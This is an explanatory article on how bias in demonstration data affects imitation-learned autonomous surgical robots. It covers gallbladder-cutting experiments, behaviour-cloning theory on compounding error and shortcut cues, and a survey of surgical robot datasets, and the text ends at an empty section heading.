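# Training-data bias in autonomous surgical robots

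## How surgical robots learn from demonstrations, and what bias in their data means

An autonomous surgical robot performs some part of an operation without a surgeon steering each movement. Several experimental robots learn to do this by imitation. Researchers record people performing a task with the robot's instruments, and a program, called a policy, learns to reproduce the recorded movements. Each recording is called a demonstration. Training-data bias is a systematic difference between the cases, operators or conditions in the demonstrations and those the robot will encounter later. It affects what the policy learns, and the effect can go unnoticed until the robot works on tissue unlike any in its training data.

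Gallbladder removal is a well-measured example. Before taking the organ out, a surgeon clips the cystic duct, the tube that drains it, and the artery that feeds it, and then cuts both. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught a robot to make the cut on a phantom, an artificial model of the organ. They recorded 700 demonstrations, varying the lighting, the position of the phantom and the starting pose of the scissors to make the data less uniform. One policy, using a standard design called the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), then made the cut on the phantom without hurting other tissue in 16 of 20 trials. On real gallbladders outside the body, with ordinary anatomy, it succeeded in 3 of 20. Two larger policies fell from 10 successes to none and from 16 to 4. The team found that policies trained only on the phantom often got the depth wrong or approached the wrong tube, which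 in a patient might be the main bile duct.

Twenty trials is a small number, but chance does not plausibly explain a fall from 16 to 3. The robot, the scissors and the task stayed the same.

### Teleoperation, autonomy and learned policies

Most robotic surgery today is teleoperation. The surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of hand controls, and robotic arms at the operating table repeat the movements, scaled down and with the tremor filtered out. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) describes this leader–follower arrangement and names Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system as its most established example. Teleoperation suits imitation learning because the machine already measures every movement the surgeon makes. However, regulation and manufacturers often block access to motion data from hospital operations, as Chen and colleagues note.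 Most researchers therefore work with the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of the robot that gives access to its kinematics, the recorded positions and movements of the instruments.

Several scales grade how much a robot does by itself. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) use five levels in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. At level 1, the surgeon controls the robot continuously. A level 2 robot can carry out preset actions for one specific task, and a level 3 robot can also make a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews. Levels 4 and 5 are high and full autonomy. Of the 49 robots they found with clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, 42 were at level 1 and none were above level 3. Level numbers are not always comparable between authors. Lee and colleagues put a robot that mills bone for joint replacements at level 3, while Gumbs,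 Croner and Couffinhal (2026) put the same kind of machine at level 4 in *Surgery 4.0*. Much research aims at shared autonomy, in which the robot moves by itself while a surgeon makes some of the decisions and can take over.

For training-data bias, a robot's level of autonomy matters less than how its movements are generated. The bone-milling robot uses an engineered planner. Software computes a cutting path from a scan of the patient, the surgeon approves it, and the machine executes it. Gumbs and colleagues describe the autonomy already in clinical use as "programmed rather than learned". Engineers can inspect such a plan before anyone switches on the cutter. A learned policy has no such plan to inspect. It turns the current camera image into the next movement, and what it does in a given situation depends on which demonstrations resembled that situation. The distinction is not absolute,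 because an engineered system can contain learned parts, such as software that recognises anatomy, and those parts can carry bias too.

### From recordings to movements

Imitation learning starts with a person controlling the robot from a console. In the gallbladder experiment, an operator teleoperated the robot through the cut while the system recorded images from the endoscope and a small camera on the instrument, along with the robot's kinematics.

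Software then pairs the images at each moment with the movement that came next. Chen and colleagues describe that movement by the change in the instrument's position, the change in its orientation, and the angle of its jaws. The policy, f, takes the images from a given moment, o, and outputs a movement, f(o). Training adjusts the internal numbers of f, over many thousands of such pairs, to make the average difference between f(o) and the movement the operator made next, a, as small as possible.

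The robot feeds the policy a live image, carries out the movement the policy predicts, and repeats the cycle. The ACT policy predicted 60 small movements at a time, or two seconds of motion, and the robot carried out 20 of them before the policy predicted again.

Training rewards the program for matching the operator's movements, so it can learn to use any visual cue that helps, including the colour of a particular plastic. The procedure doesn't teach it what a duct is or why the tube beside it matters.

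Some newer policies start from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements. Both larger policies in the gallbladder experiment were of this type, and one had already been trained on a large body of surgical robot data, but they still failed on most of the real tissue.

The choice of what to demonstrate also matters. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen in training. Its training set had about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders, according to the *SRT-H* project page (2025). In some of these, the operator deliberately put the robot into a bad position, with a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and then showed how to recover. A dataset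 of only clean successes would contain no examples of recovery. Unlike the phantom-trained policy, this one was both trained and tested on pig tissue.

The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and over many attempts settles on those that bring more reward in total. A robot cannot be allowed to learn this way on patients, so it practises in simulation. *General-purpose foundation models for increased autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Schmidgall, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains that this has worked less well in surgery than for walking robots because simulators do not reproduce soft tissue well as it stretches, tears and is cut. The simulator's approximations then bias what the robot learns. Imitation avoids this problem by using real recordings, but the quality of the demonstrations limits the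 quality of the policy.

### Where researchers test a policy

A success rate means little without knowing the setting in which it was measured. Simulation is the least realistic setting and the cheapest. Phantoms come next, ranging from peg boards to anatomically accurate soft organs. Ex vivo tests use real tissue outside a living body, often from a butcher. The tissue's surface looks right and the tissue deforms, but it does not move with breathing and its vessels carry no blood under pressure. In vivo tests use a living body, normally an animal's if the policy is experimental. Tests on patients add human anatomy, disease and scars from earlier operations.

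Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, turned part of this order into a five-step scale of environmental complexity, from a training phantom at the bottom to living tissue with all its natural motion at the top. The scale is useful shorthand, but its steps are broad. Step four includes both accurate soft phantoms and ex vivo organs, although the ACT policy dropped from 16 successes to 3 across a similar boundary. The top step likewise groups healthy pigs with sick people.

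A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a robot was trained in and those it is used in. A case unlike those in the training data is called out-of-distribution. Moving a robot from one setting to the next nearly always causes some shift. Bias in the training data, which can enter in several ways, is one reason a policy cannot handle that shift.

### How bias enters the data

Training data is most plainly biased when it leaves out a kind of case. In some patients the duct and the artery lie in switched positions, and a policy trained only on the usual layout has no example of what to do. Chen and colleagues tested this on gallbladders with the two tubes switched or only partly dissected. The phantom-trained ACT policy scored 3 of 20, the same as on ordinary tissue. Because the policy was already failing nearly everywhere, the result can't show how much the unusual anatomy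 reduces performance beyond the effect of moving from phantom to tissue. Training data also often lacks operations that went wrong. Schmidgall and colleagues note that records of medical failure are especially hard to find, although a policy needs them to learn what to avoid.

Selection leaves gaps in the data even when a hospital treats every kind of patient. Nagy and Haidegger give an example from the assessment of surgeons, in which a beginner may have a lower death rate than an expert by taking only low-risk patients while the expert accepts the hard ones. The same kind of selection would distort a training set. If a hospital records mostly its trainees' operations, the policy learns from easy patients, and if surgeons submit only recordings they are proud of, it learns from operations that went smoothly.

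The habits of the people who demonstrate are another source of bias. In the *Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2023), a collection of recorded gallbladder procedures, the surgeons all followed one institution's standard technique. This makes the recordings consistent, but a policy trained on them would learn that institution's way of doing the operation. *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (Borgioli et al., 2024) offers recordings from seven surgeons with varied backgrounds and experience, who worked on pig livers with a dVRK. Individual style does show in motion data. *Motion2Vec* (2020) trained models to predict instrument positions from surgical video and found that a separate model for each surgeon, with an average error of 0.94 centimetres, did better than a single model for all of them. A policy trained on pooled recordings has to compromise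 between styles, and the surgeon who contributed the most recordings influences it most.

Errors in the motion labels are harder to see, because the video looks fine. The dVRK calculates the position of its instrument tip from sensors in its joints, and small errors add up along the arm. *Caveats on the first-generation da Vinci Research Kit* (2022) reports discrepancies of up to 1.02 millimetres between the recorded and true tip positions, with an error that changes over time. A surgeon at the console corrects for this by eye without noticing, but a policy that learns from the recorded positions gets no such correction. The errors are larger when there are no sensors and software must estimate the motion from video. Using their own method, Chen and colleagues measured average errors of 6.3 millimetres for a needle driver and 9.5 for curved scissors, while the cystic duct is only a few millimetres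 wide. These errors are bias only when they are systematic. An estimate that always places the scissors too deep teaches the policy to cut too deep, whereas random errors tend to cancel over many demonstrations.

A policy trained on data from a single robot or camera is fitted to that equipment. *Improving the realism of robotic surgery simulation* (2024) attributes part of a robot's positioning error to mechanical defects and manufacturing tolerances that differ from one unit to the next, so even two robots of the same model will not move identically. Chen and colleagues trained and tested on the same dVRK system, and they say their results do not cover other robots, cameras or operating rooms. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) tries to reduce this dependence by pooling 780 hours of video and kinematics from more than 50 institutions and several makes of robot. It describes earlier medical robot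 datasets as small, rarely shared and limited to one type of machine.

Finally, the data can be biased by which patients it includes. A hospital that cannot afford to capture and manage good recordings contributes none, and *Evolving surgical teams* gives this as a reason poorer regions are systematically under-represented when developers build surgical AI. Suppose that patients in such a region tend to reach surgery later, with more inflamed and scarred gallbladders. A policy trained on data from richer hospitals would then have too few examples of such tissue, even if no one had selected patients by where they lived.

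### Bias and scarcity

Bias in training data is different from scarcity, though people often describe it as a shortage of data. A scarce dataset samples the right cases but too few of them, so more recording fixes it. A hospital that records every gallbladder operation will eventually capture one in which the duct and artery are switched, but a hospital that records only the easy operations may never capture one, however long it keeps recording.

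Chen and colleagues tested the difference directly with a second task, in which the robot picks up a suture needle. They trained each of three policies once on 500 demonstrations from a practice pad and once on 1,000 from the same pad. Across the three policies, total successes on the pad rose from 48 to 50 in 60 trials. They fell from 11 to 5 on pig liver and gallbladder, and from 6 to 5 on chicken breast with artificial blood. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra data made the policies more specialised to the pad, but the drop on pig tissue could be chance with so few trials, and more are needed to support that explanation. Still, doubling the data brought no sign of the improvement expected if scarcity were the only problem, so the policies needed different demonstrations.

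### The worry about patient groups

*The Risk of Clinical Data Collection Biases In Fully Autonomous Medical Robots* (Vrasmasu, 2022) was an early public statement of the concern. Mihai Vrasmasu, a partner at the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, represents companies that face liability claims over medical devices and drugs. He wrote the article in February 2022 in response to news that a robot had rejoined the intestines of four pigs without human intervention (the STAR trial). He noted that clinical trials and patient registries have long under-represented some minorities, and that algorithms that learned to detect melanoma from images of white skin had struggled with cancerous moles on darker skin. He argued that a robot relying on flawed clinical data would likewise perform poorly, and that a manufacturer that took no steps against this could face claims of defective design.

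The note is short, and it names no study for the melanoma example and no robot that had failed a group of patients. The pig trial that prompted it was also a poor example of the problem, since Chen and colleagues list that trial among early systems that often relied on specialised sensing, planning or control. Others have since repeated the warning. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2024 that machine learning may carry biases in its training data into automated surgical tasks, and *Evolving surgical teams* adds that models trained mainly on one demographic will do worse on a broader population.

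The analogy with melanoma classifiers needs testing before anyone relies on it. Skin colour is part of every image a melanoma classifier receives, but an endoscope inside the abdomen shows fat, inflammation, scarring and the course of the vessels instead. These may differ greatly, slightly or not at all between groups of patients, depending on the operation and how early people get treatment. The analogy could also understate the danger, because a doctor can review a classifier's wrong answer, while a robot's wrong movement may cut tissue before anyone can correct it. Testing the analogy would require researchers to count a policy's results separately for each subgroup of patients or cases that share a trait. The nearest evidence so far comes from programs that interpret surgical video.

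## Theory: how gaps in demonstrations become errors in an operation

The worry about under-represented patients has a basis in the formula that imitation learning minimises. As before, the policy predicts a movement f(o) from an image o, and a is the operator's own movement. Let ℓ(f(o), a) measure the error, the gap between the two. Over N recorded moments, the formula is the average error:

L(f) = (1/N) × [ℓ(f(o₁), a₁) + ℓ(f(o₂), a₂) + … + ℓ(f(o_N), a_N)]

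Researchers call this form of imitation learning behaviour cloning. A low value of L does not indicate how large the error is on any one kind of case, or what happens once the policy's own movements determine what the camera shows next.

### Rare cases carry little weight

Every recorded moment counts equally in L. Sorting the moments into k kinds of case, such as ordinary and switched anatomy, puts the same quantity in another form:

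L(f) = ρ₁L₁(f) + ρ₂L₂(f) + … + ρₖLₖ(f)

Here ρᵢ is the share of recorded moments that belong to kind i, and Lᵢ is the average error on them. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) derive this form in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*. Suppose switched anatomy supplies 2% of the moments and the policy has the same average error on every kind. Halving its error on switched anatomy then lowers L by about as much as cutting its error on all the other cases by 1%.

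The shares are based on the number of recorded moments, so brief events also get little weight. A two-second cut in a ten-minute recording supplies one three-hundredth of the data, and the formula doesn't give it more weight for being dangerous.

Since no error is negative, ρᵢLᵢ cannot exceed L, and so Lᵢ ≤ L/ρᵢ. For a kind of case with a 2% share, the error can be up to 50 times the average. For a kind with no demonstrations, the formula gives no limit. A large network's error may be far below this maximum if the images let it tell the two kinds apart. Parekh and colleagues also show that when a policy cannot treat the kinds separately and has a single adjustable number θ, it learns the weighted average of the values that each kind requires, θ = ρ₁θ₁ + … + ρₖθₖ. If ordinary anatomy requires a movement to the left and switched anatomy requires one to the right, the average will be close to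 the leftward movement when most demonstrations show ordinary anatomy. Real policies have millions of adjustable numbers, so the example shows the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its size.

Parekh and colleagues then tested the effect on a simulated arm that picked up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. A balanced training set had 21 demonstrations for each region. When they cut any one region to 9 demonstrations and raised the other two to 27, success in the region with 9 fell significantly. The total stayed at 63, so a smaller dataset overall cannot explain the drop. However, that region had both fewer demonstrations and a smaller share of the total, and either or both could have caused it.

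*Beyond the Majority* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that changed only the rare tasks' share of training. A policy trained on ten simulated household tasks, with 5 to 46 demonstrations each, succeeded in 26.5% of trials. Showing it the rare tasks more often during training, at three different strengths, left success between 25.1% and 27.1%. Success rose to 36.1% when the team created new demonstrations by taking approach movements from the common tasks and substituting the objects from the rare ones. Parekh and colleagues did gain from giving each group equal weight, but their rare groups still had 9 or 10 demonstrations of a simple task. Extra weight probably helps only as far as the rare recordings already differ from one another. With three recordings of a switched duct, extra weight would mostly teach the policy those three recordings.

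Zhu and colleagues found that, in rare tasks, the policy trained on the uneven dataset was about four times as likely as one trained on the full dataset to fail while approaching the object, and 1.6 times as likely to fail after reaching it. Part of that gap reflects less data overall, because the uneven dataset had 154 demonstrations and the full one had 435. The success rate on the most common task fell from 78.9% to 56.7%, even though that task kept all 46 of its demonstrations.

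The kind of failure matters as much as its frequency. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* that when the images give too little evidence for a rare task, the policy increasingly falls back on movements from common tasks. If surgical policies behave the same way, a robot faced with a duct hidden under fat would make its usual movement in the wrong place instead of stopping.

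### Small mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations

Training measures a policy's error on images produced by the operator's movements, but in use the policy's own movements produce the next image. If the policy brings the scissors two millimetres too deep, the camera shows tissue pressed in a way that no demonstrator pressed it. The next prediction is then less reliable, and the scissors may end up further from the correct position, a process called compounding error.

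Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in situations that the expert encounters. If J is the total expected cost, then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

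The bound contains T squared because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and in the worst case it never recovers, so up to T remaining steps go wrong as well. With 100 steps and ε = 0.0001, this adds at most one extra bad step per operation on average. With 200 steps, it adds at most four. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the bound is tight, meaning that for some problems the number of bad steps does grow this fast.

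The bound assumes that the policy starts from the same range of situations as the expert did. A patient with anatomy missing from the training data breaks that assumption before the first movement. For anatomy that is present but rare, the ceiling from the objective determines how large ε can be in the bound. If the average ε is 0.0001 but one anatomy supplies 2% of the data, ε for that anatomy could be as high as 0.005. The limit then rises from one bad step in 100 to 50 in 100.

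Even without compounding error, a long operation requires each step to be very reliable. If an operation has 17 steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, all 17 succeed in 42% of operations (0.95¹⁷). For 95% of operations to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption. If the same 5% of patients caused the failure at every step, 95% of operations would succeed, and if no patient had more than one failure, only 15% would. Retries and a supervising surgeon would improve all of these figures. Errors can also compound between steps, because a step that technically succeeds but leaves the tissue awkwardly placed makes the next one harder.

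### Training on the policy's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Researchers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. They then let it perform the task, sometimes with the expert taking some of the steps, and record the situations it gets into. The expert states the right action for each one. The researchers add these pairs to the dataset, train a new policy on the whole dataset, and repeat. Over the rounds, the dataset comes to include the situations that the policy's own errors create.

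With enough rounds, the extra cost falls from T²ε to roughly uTε, where ε is now measured in the situations the policies themselves reach. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A surgeon can release a bad grasp and try again within a few steps, so u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But a surgeon can't undo a cut through the main bile duct, so for that error u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the original one.

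DAgger also requires letting a half-trained policy operate, which researchers can do on a phantom or on animal tissue from a butcher but not on a patient. Recovery demonstrations, like those in Kim and colleagues' training set, avoid this because the operator stages the mistakes. But the operator has to guess which mistakes the policy will make.

Random disturbances can replace some of that guesswork. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding noise to the expert's movements during demonstrations can prevent the worst compounding of errors without repeated rounds of questions to the expert. The proof assumes that the expert can bring the system back after a small disturbance, which is reasonable while the scissors are moving towards the duct but not once they close.

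### Newer results on how fast errors grow

The extra cost of imitation does not always grow with the square of T. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed behaviour cloning with a different measure of error, the logarithmic loss, which rewards a policy for giving high probability to the action the expert took. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the policy applies one rule at every step, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the total cost also has a fixed range, as when an operation counts only as a success or a failure, the extra cost need not grow with T at all. In this setting DAgger cannot do better without further assumptions, although Foster and colleagues expect it to have practical benefits that the theory does not capture.

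Their main results require that at least one of the policies under consideration can match the expert exactly. This condition would fail if a surgeon decided where to cut partly from a scan that the policy never receives.

Another difficulty is that surgical movements are continuous. A policy that is off by a hundredth of a millimetre has not matched the surgeon's action, and the favourable results depend on matching it. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, much faster than the square of that number. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself. The result covers policies that respond smoothly to the current situation and choose one movement at a time. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around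 the expert's usual path avoid the problem. In an unstable system, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can avoid it in the worst case.

Action chunking is one way around the result for stable systems. The policy predicts several movements at once and carries them out before taking a new observation. The ACT policy from the gallbladder experiment predicts 20 movements at a time. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compare the worst cases under one set of assumptions. Over T steps, error can grow by a factor of about 2ᵀ for a policy that moves one step at a time, and by at most about (k+1)^(T/k) for one that commits to k steps. For 60 steps and k = 20, the factors are about 10¹⁸ and 9,000, though neither is a prediction for a real robot.

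This is because an older image predates the latest errors, so it looks more like the training data. Lazzati and colleagues confirmed this with policies that chose one movement at a time from a deliberately old image. These policies succeeded 94.0% of the time on 90 simulated household tasks, compared with 89.2% with chunks and 68.9% for a policy that used the current image.

The worst case also depends on the type of command. Lazzati and colleagues find that it falls to about T², or T²/k with chunks, when each command gives the instrument an absolute position. Chen and colleagues' surgical policies output changes in position instead, so this result may not apply to them. Some vision-language-action models round each movement to one of a fixed set of values. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that the rounding error grows no faster than a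 power of T, provided the system is stable and the policy meets a particular smoothness condition.

Compounding errors may also explain less than their prominence in the theory suggests. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied how long a policy acted before taking a new observation. Compounding errors strongly affected the best interval only with the smallest training set, 100 demonstrations. With larger sets, the best interval was influenced more by whether the demonstrator's next action depended on anything besides the current situation, as it does when a person pauses to check a grip.

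In surgery, much depends on which parts of an operation are stable. Tissue tends to spring back after being pushed aside, but not after being cut. None of these results makes ε small for anatomy missing from the demonstrations.

### Cues that merely accompany the right action

A policy can also predict the operator's movements well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car. One policy learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Another learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. The first policy learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well. When this policy drives the car, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second policy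 drives better even though it has less information.

The same pattern appeared in an earlier driving simulation that de Haan and colleagues cite. A policy given the car's past path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other policy did, and its collision figure was nearly twice as high. Testing on held-out recordings can't reveal this fault because they still contain the misleading cue.

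A person's previous action is a common cue of this kind. Movements are smooth, so repeating the last one is usually a good guess. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. One remedy is to withhold the input. The developers of a policy for operating on rabbits did this with the position of the robot's jaws. However, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) points out that other tasks may need the withheld information. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs. They then found the right subset by running the network on the task, or by asking an expert about situations in which different subsets led to different actions.

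In gallbladder surgery, the cue could be the side on which the duct appears. If the duct lies to the left of the artery in nearly every demonstration, "cut the tube on the left" fits the data about as well as "cut the duct", and it may be easier to learn. This fault would be harder to detect than the brake-light fault, which any road test would reveal because the light misleads the policy as soon as it starts to drive. A policy that relied on the duct's side could pass a long series of tests on ordinary anatomy and fail only when the positions of the duct and artery are switched.

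Real robots pick up incidental cues like this. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each usually came with a particular background colour, and the policy came to depend on the colour. After the researchers traced the failures to horizontal pulls in front of a white background and rebalanced the data, the policy succeeded in 84% of trials.

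Pooling data from several places can create such cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a robot learned one instruction from demonstrations filmed at one camera angle and a second instruction from demonstrations filmed at another. When the researchers gave it the second instruction with the camera at the first angle, it carried out the first instruction. For two collections that share neither tasks nor camera angles, Xing and colleagues calculate how much the angle reveals about the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, as 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety of tasks and angles within the collections, in bits. With no variety, the value is 1 and the angle fully identifies the task. If each collection has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, C is 8 and the value falls to one third.

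Suppose one hospital contributes recordings of routine gallbladder removals and a specialist centre contributes difficult ones, and their endoscopes produce images with different colours. A policy could learn to tell routine operations from difficult ones by the colour of the image. Adding more recordings with the same split would leave that cue in place, but recording some difficult cases at the first hospital and some routine ones at the specialist centre would weaken it.

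### A subgroup hidden in an average

Suppose that 95% of patients have ordinary anatomy, on which a policy succeeds 99% of the time, and that the other 5% have anatomy on which it succeeds half the time. The overall success rate is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 96.6%. This rate is high, but it does not show how unevenly the risk is spread. In 1,000 operations, the robot would fail in about 25 of the 50 patients in the subgroup and about 10 of the other 950.

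A small trial would probably miss this. The probability that eight randomly chosen patients include nobody from the subgroup is 0.95⁸, or 66%. The chance that all eight operations succeed is higher, about 76%, because the policy also succeeds in some of the unusual cases. A perfect record in eight operations, like the one Kim and colleagues reported on pig gallbladders, is therefore compatible with a flaw of this size.

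A test would need 59 random patients to have a 95% chance of including even one with the unusual anatomy, and 119 to have the same chance of seeing the policy fail on one. Measuring the failure rate takes many more. About 400 random patients would include 20 with the unusual anatomy, whereas a tester who selects patients for that anatomy needs only those 20. Such selection works only for traits that someone has thought to look for.

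### What theory leaves to measurement

The 5% and 50% in that example are illustrative, and theory can't supply the real values. Researchers have to count how often each anatomy occurs among patients and in the training data, and measure a policy's error on each. The factor u in DAgger's guarantee depends on how often a surgeon who takes over can still repair the mistake. Researchers can test whether a particular policy relies on the side of the duct by switching the sides and observing what it does.

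The experiments behind the theory used driving simulators, video games, and robot arms that handle bowls, blocks and drawers. A bowl, unlike living tissue, keeps its shape when a gripper touches it, and it can be picked up again after a fall. So the effects on tissue could be smaller or larger than in any of those tests.

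## Surveys of the data: what surgical demonstrations record and leave out

Of the five main public surgical datasets that pair video with kinematics, only one gives enough information to count how often unusual gallbladder anatomy appears. In that dataset the count is zero, because its creators excluded every specimen whose anatomy looked abnormal.

The demonstrations for Kim and colleagues' gallbladder robot came from the ImitateCholec dataset, and *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team made it. *SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the suturing dataset of the same name. The other three datasets are JIGSAWS, an older set of training exercises; the expanded CRCD of Oh and colleagues; and *Open-H-Embodiment*, which appeared in April 2026 and is by far the largest. Open-H also contains versions of SutureBot, CRCD and the ImitateCholec recordings,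 so adding up the hours below would count some of them twice.

| Dataset | Hours | Setting | Robot | Operators | Procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIGSAWS | about 3 | practice models | da Vinci | 8 people, novice to expert | suturing, knot tying, needle passing |
| SutureBot | about 6 | one type of suture pad | dVRK-Si | not identified | one stitch, in three parts |
| Expanded CRCD | about 7 | pig livers, ex vivo | first-generation dVRK | 7 surgeons | most steps of gallbladder removal |
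| ImitateCholec | about 20 | 34 pig gallbladders, ex vivo | dVRK-Si | 2 research assistants | clipping and cutting the duct and artery |
| Open-H-Embodiment | 780 | simulation to patients | 20 platforms | varies by contributor | 33 families of task |

### Practice models and pig organs

For over ten years, researchers relied mainly on the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set (JIGSAWS), produced by Johns Hopkins University and Intuitive Surgical. Eight people each performed three exercises up to five times. Experts reported more than 100 hours of practice on surgical robots and novices fewer than 10, according to *An Automated Skill Assessment Framework Based on Visual Motion Signals*. The design allows 120 trials, but the released set has 103, at least partly because some recordings were corrupted, according to *Motion analysis of the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working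 Set*.

The recordings are also very alike. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery with Multimodal Attention* points out that each suturing demonstration lasts about a minute and a half, that the instruments are in similar positions and move in similar directions, and that the camera never moves. A standard way to test a program on JIGSAWS, used in *Blob representation of robotic surgical scenes for position-aware video generation*, is to hold back one participant's trials. This tests whether the program works for a new operator, but not whether it works on new tissue, because everyone used the same kind of practice model.

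*A surgical dataset from the da Vinci Research Kit for task automation* (Rivas-Blanco, Pérez-del-Pulgar and colleagues, 2021) covers 12 people using a dVRK, but again in three training exercises. The cameras stood in fixed positions outside the robot, and Oh and colleagues note that the images therefore differ from an endoscope's.

SutureBot has far more demonstrations (1,890), but Haworth and colleagues made every one on the same wound of the same type of pad, keeping the pad's other five wounds for testing. They did vary the pad's position, the needle's starting pose, the robot's joints and the mounting of the wrist cameras. About half of the demonstrations (952) show knot tying, and only 310 show the robot driving the needle through the wound. In 454, the operator starts from a failure and recovers. The team chose those failures by first training a policy and watching where it went wrong.

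The expanded CRCD is closer to a real operation. Its seven surgeons had each performed between 65 and 1,500 endoscopic procedures, and each worked on three fresh pig livers. Some livers had begun to decay, and in some the gallbladder was nearly the same colour as the liver, which made the task harder. However, the surgeons did not clip the artery, divide the duct and artery, or remove the gallbladder in a bag. A policy trained on this dataset would therefore have no example of the cut that Chen and colleagues' robot had to make. The livers lay on a table with no body wall around them, so the robot's arms had more room to move than they would inside a patient.

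### 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders

ImitateCholec does include the cut. Its 18,343 demonstrations are less varied than that number suggests, because they come from 34 gallbladders, or about 540 for each. To get that many, Hansen and colleagues had the operators repeat each task on the same specimen. The operators used clips with the latch disabled and stopped the scissors before the blades closed, so that the tissue stayed intact for the next attempt. Only the last repetition contains a real cut. Software later added the closing of the jaws to the kinematics of the cutting demonstrations. A policy trained on this data therefore has many examples of how to approach a tube, but much less evidence of what tissue does when the blades go through it.

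One of the two research assistants recorded 31 of the 34 specimens and 94% of the demonstrations. Neither assistant was a clinician, though a surgical resident trained both. All the gallbladders came from one supplier in Texas, and the team discarded about 10% of specimens for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. If the 34 specimens are those that remained, the team discarded about four.

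Hansen and colleagues divide the work into 17 tasks named for the left tube and the right tube, and note that the left one is typically the duct. A policy that took these labels as instructions would learn to identify the tubes by side, which bears out the earlier worry that a policy might learn to cut "the tube on the left". In this procedure, confusing the two tubes would do little harm, since each gets three clips and one cut. A third tube, which a branching artery can produce, would be more dangerous, and the team excluded specimens with that anatomy.

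### Inside the 780 hours

Open-H contains 780 hours of data: 84 from simulation, 119 from benches and phantoms, 75 ex vivo, 3 in vivo and 499 from operations on patients. By that count, 64% of the dataset is clinical, which seems to remedy all the problems described above.

In Open-H, 489 of the 499 clinical hours come from the Versius, a robot made by the British company CMR Surgical. They cover four operations: prostate removal (169 hours), hysterectomy (122), hernia repair (119) and gallbladder removal (79). Most of the other ten hours come from six recordings on a robot called BiTrack. The da Vinci supplies about 13 minutes of video from patients, and the released version has no kinematics. Eight sets of bench exercises on an older da Vinci were also released without kinematics. So a team building a policy for a da Vinci would find no patient demonstrations in Open-H that pair video from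 its own robot with the robot's movements. When the Open-H team trained its own policy, it capped the Versius recordings at 20% of training steps to stop them from dominating.

It is also unclear how many patients those hours represent, because the inventory in *Open-H-Embodiment* counts only episodes, frames and hours. The 122 hours of hysterectomy are divided into 7,432 episodes averaging about a minute each, so each episode covers only part of an operation. If each operation produced two hours of recording, the 122 hours would come from about 60 patients, and an anatomical variant found in 5% of people would appear in about three of them.

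The inventory includes only three hours of demonstrations on live animals. These cover steering an endoscope, holding tissue back, separating liver tissue and tracking an ultrasound probe, but not suturing or clipping. For gallbladder removal, it lists about 69 hours of simulation, 23 on pig organs and 79 on patients, but none on live animals. A developer who wanted to progress from dead tissue to live animals would have to record the live-animal demonstrations.

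### What the records leave out about patients and surgeons

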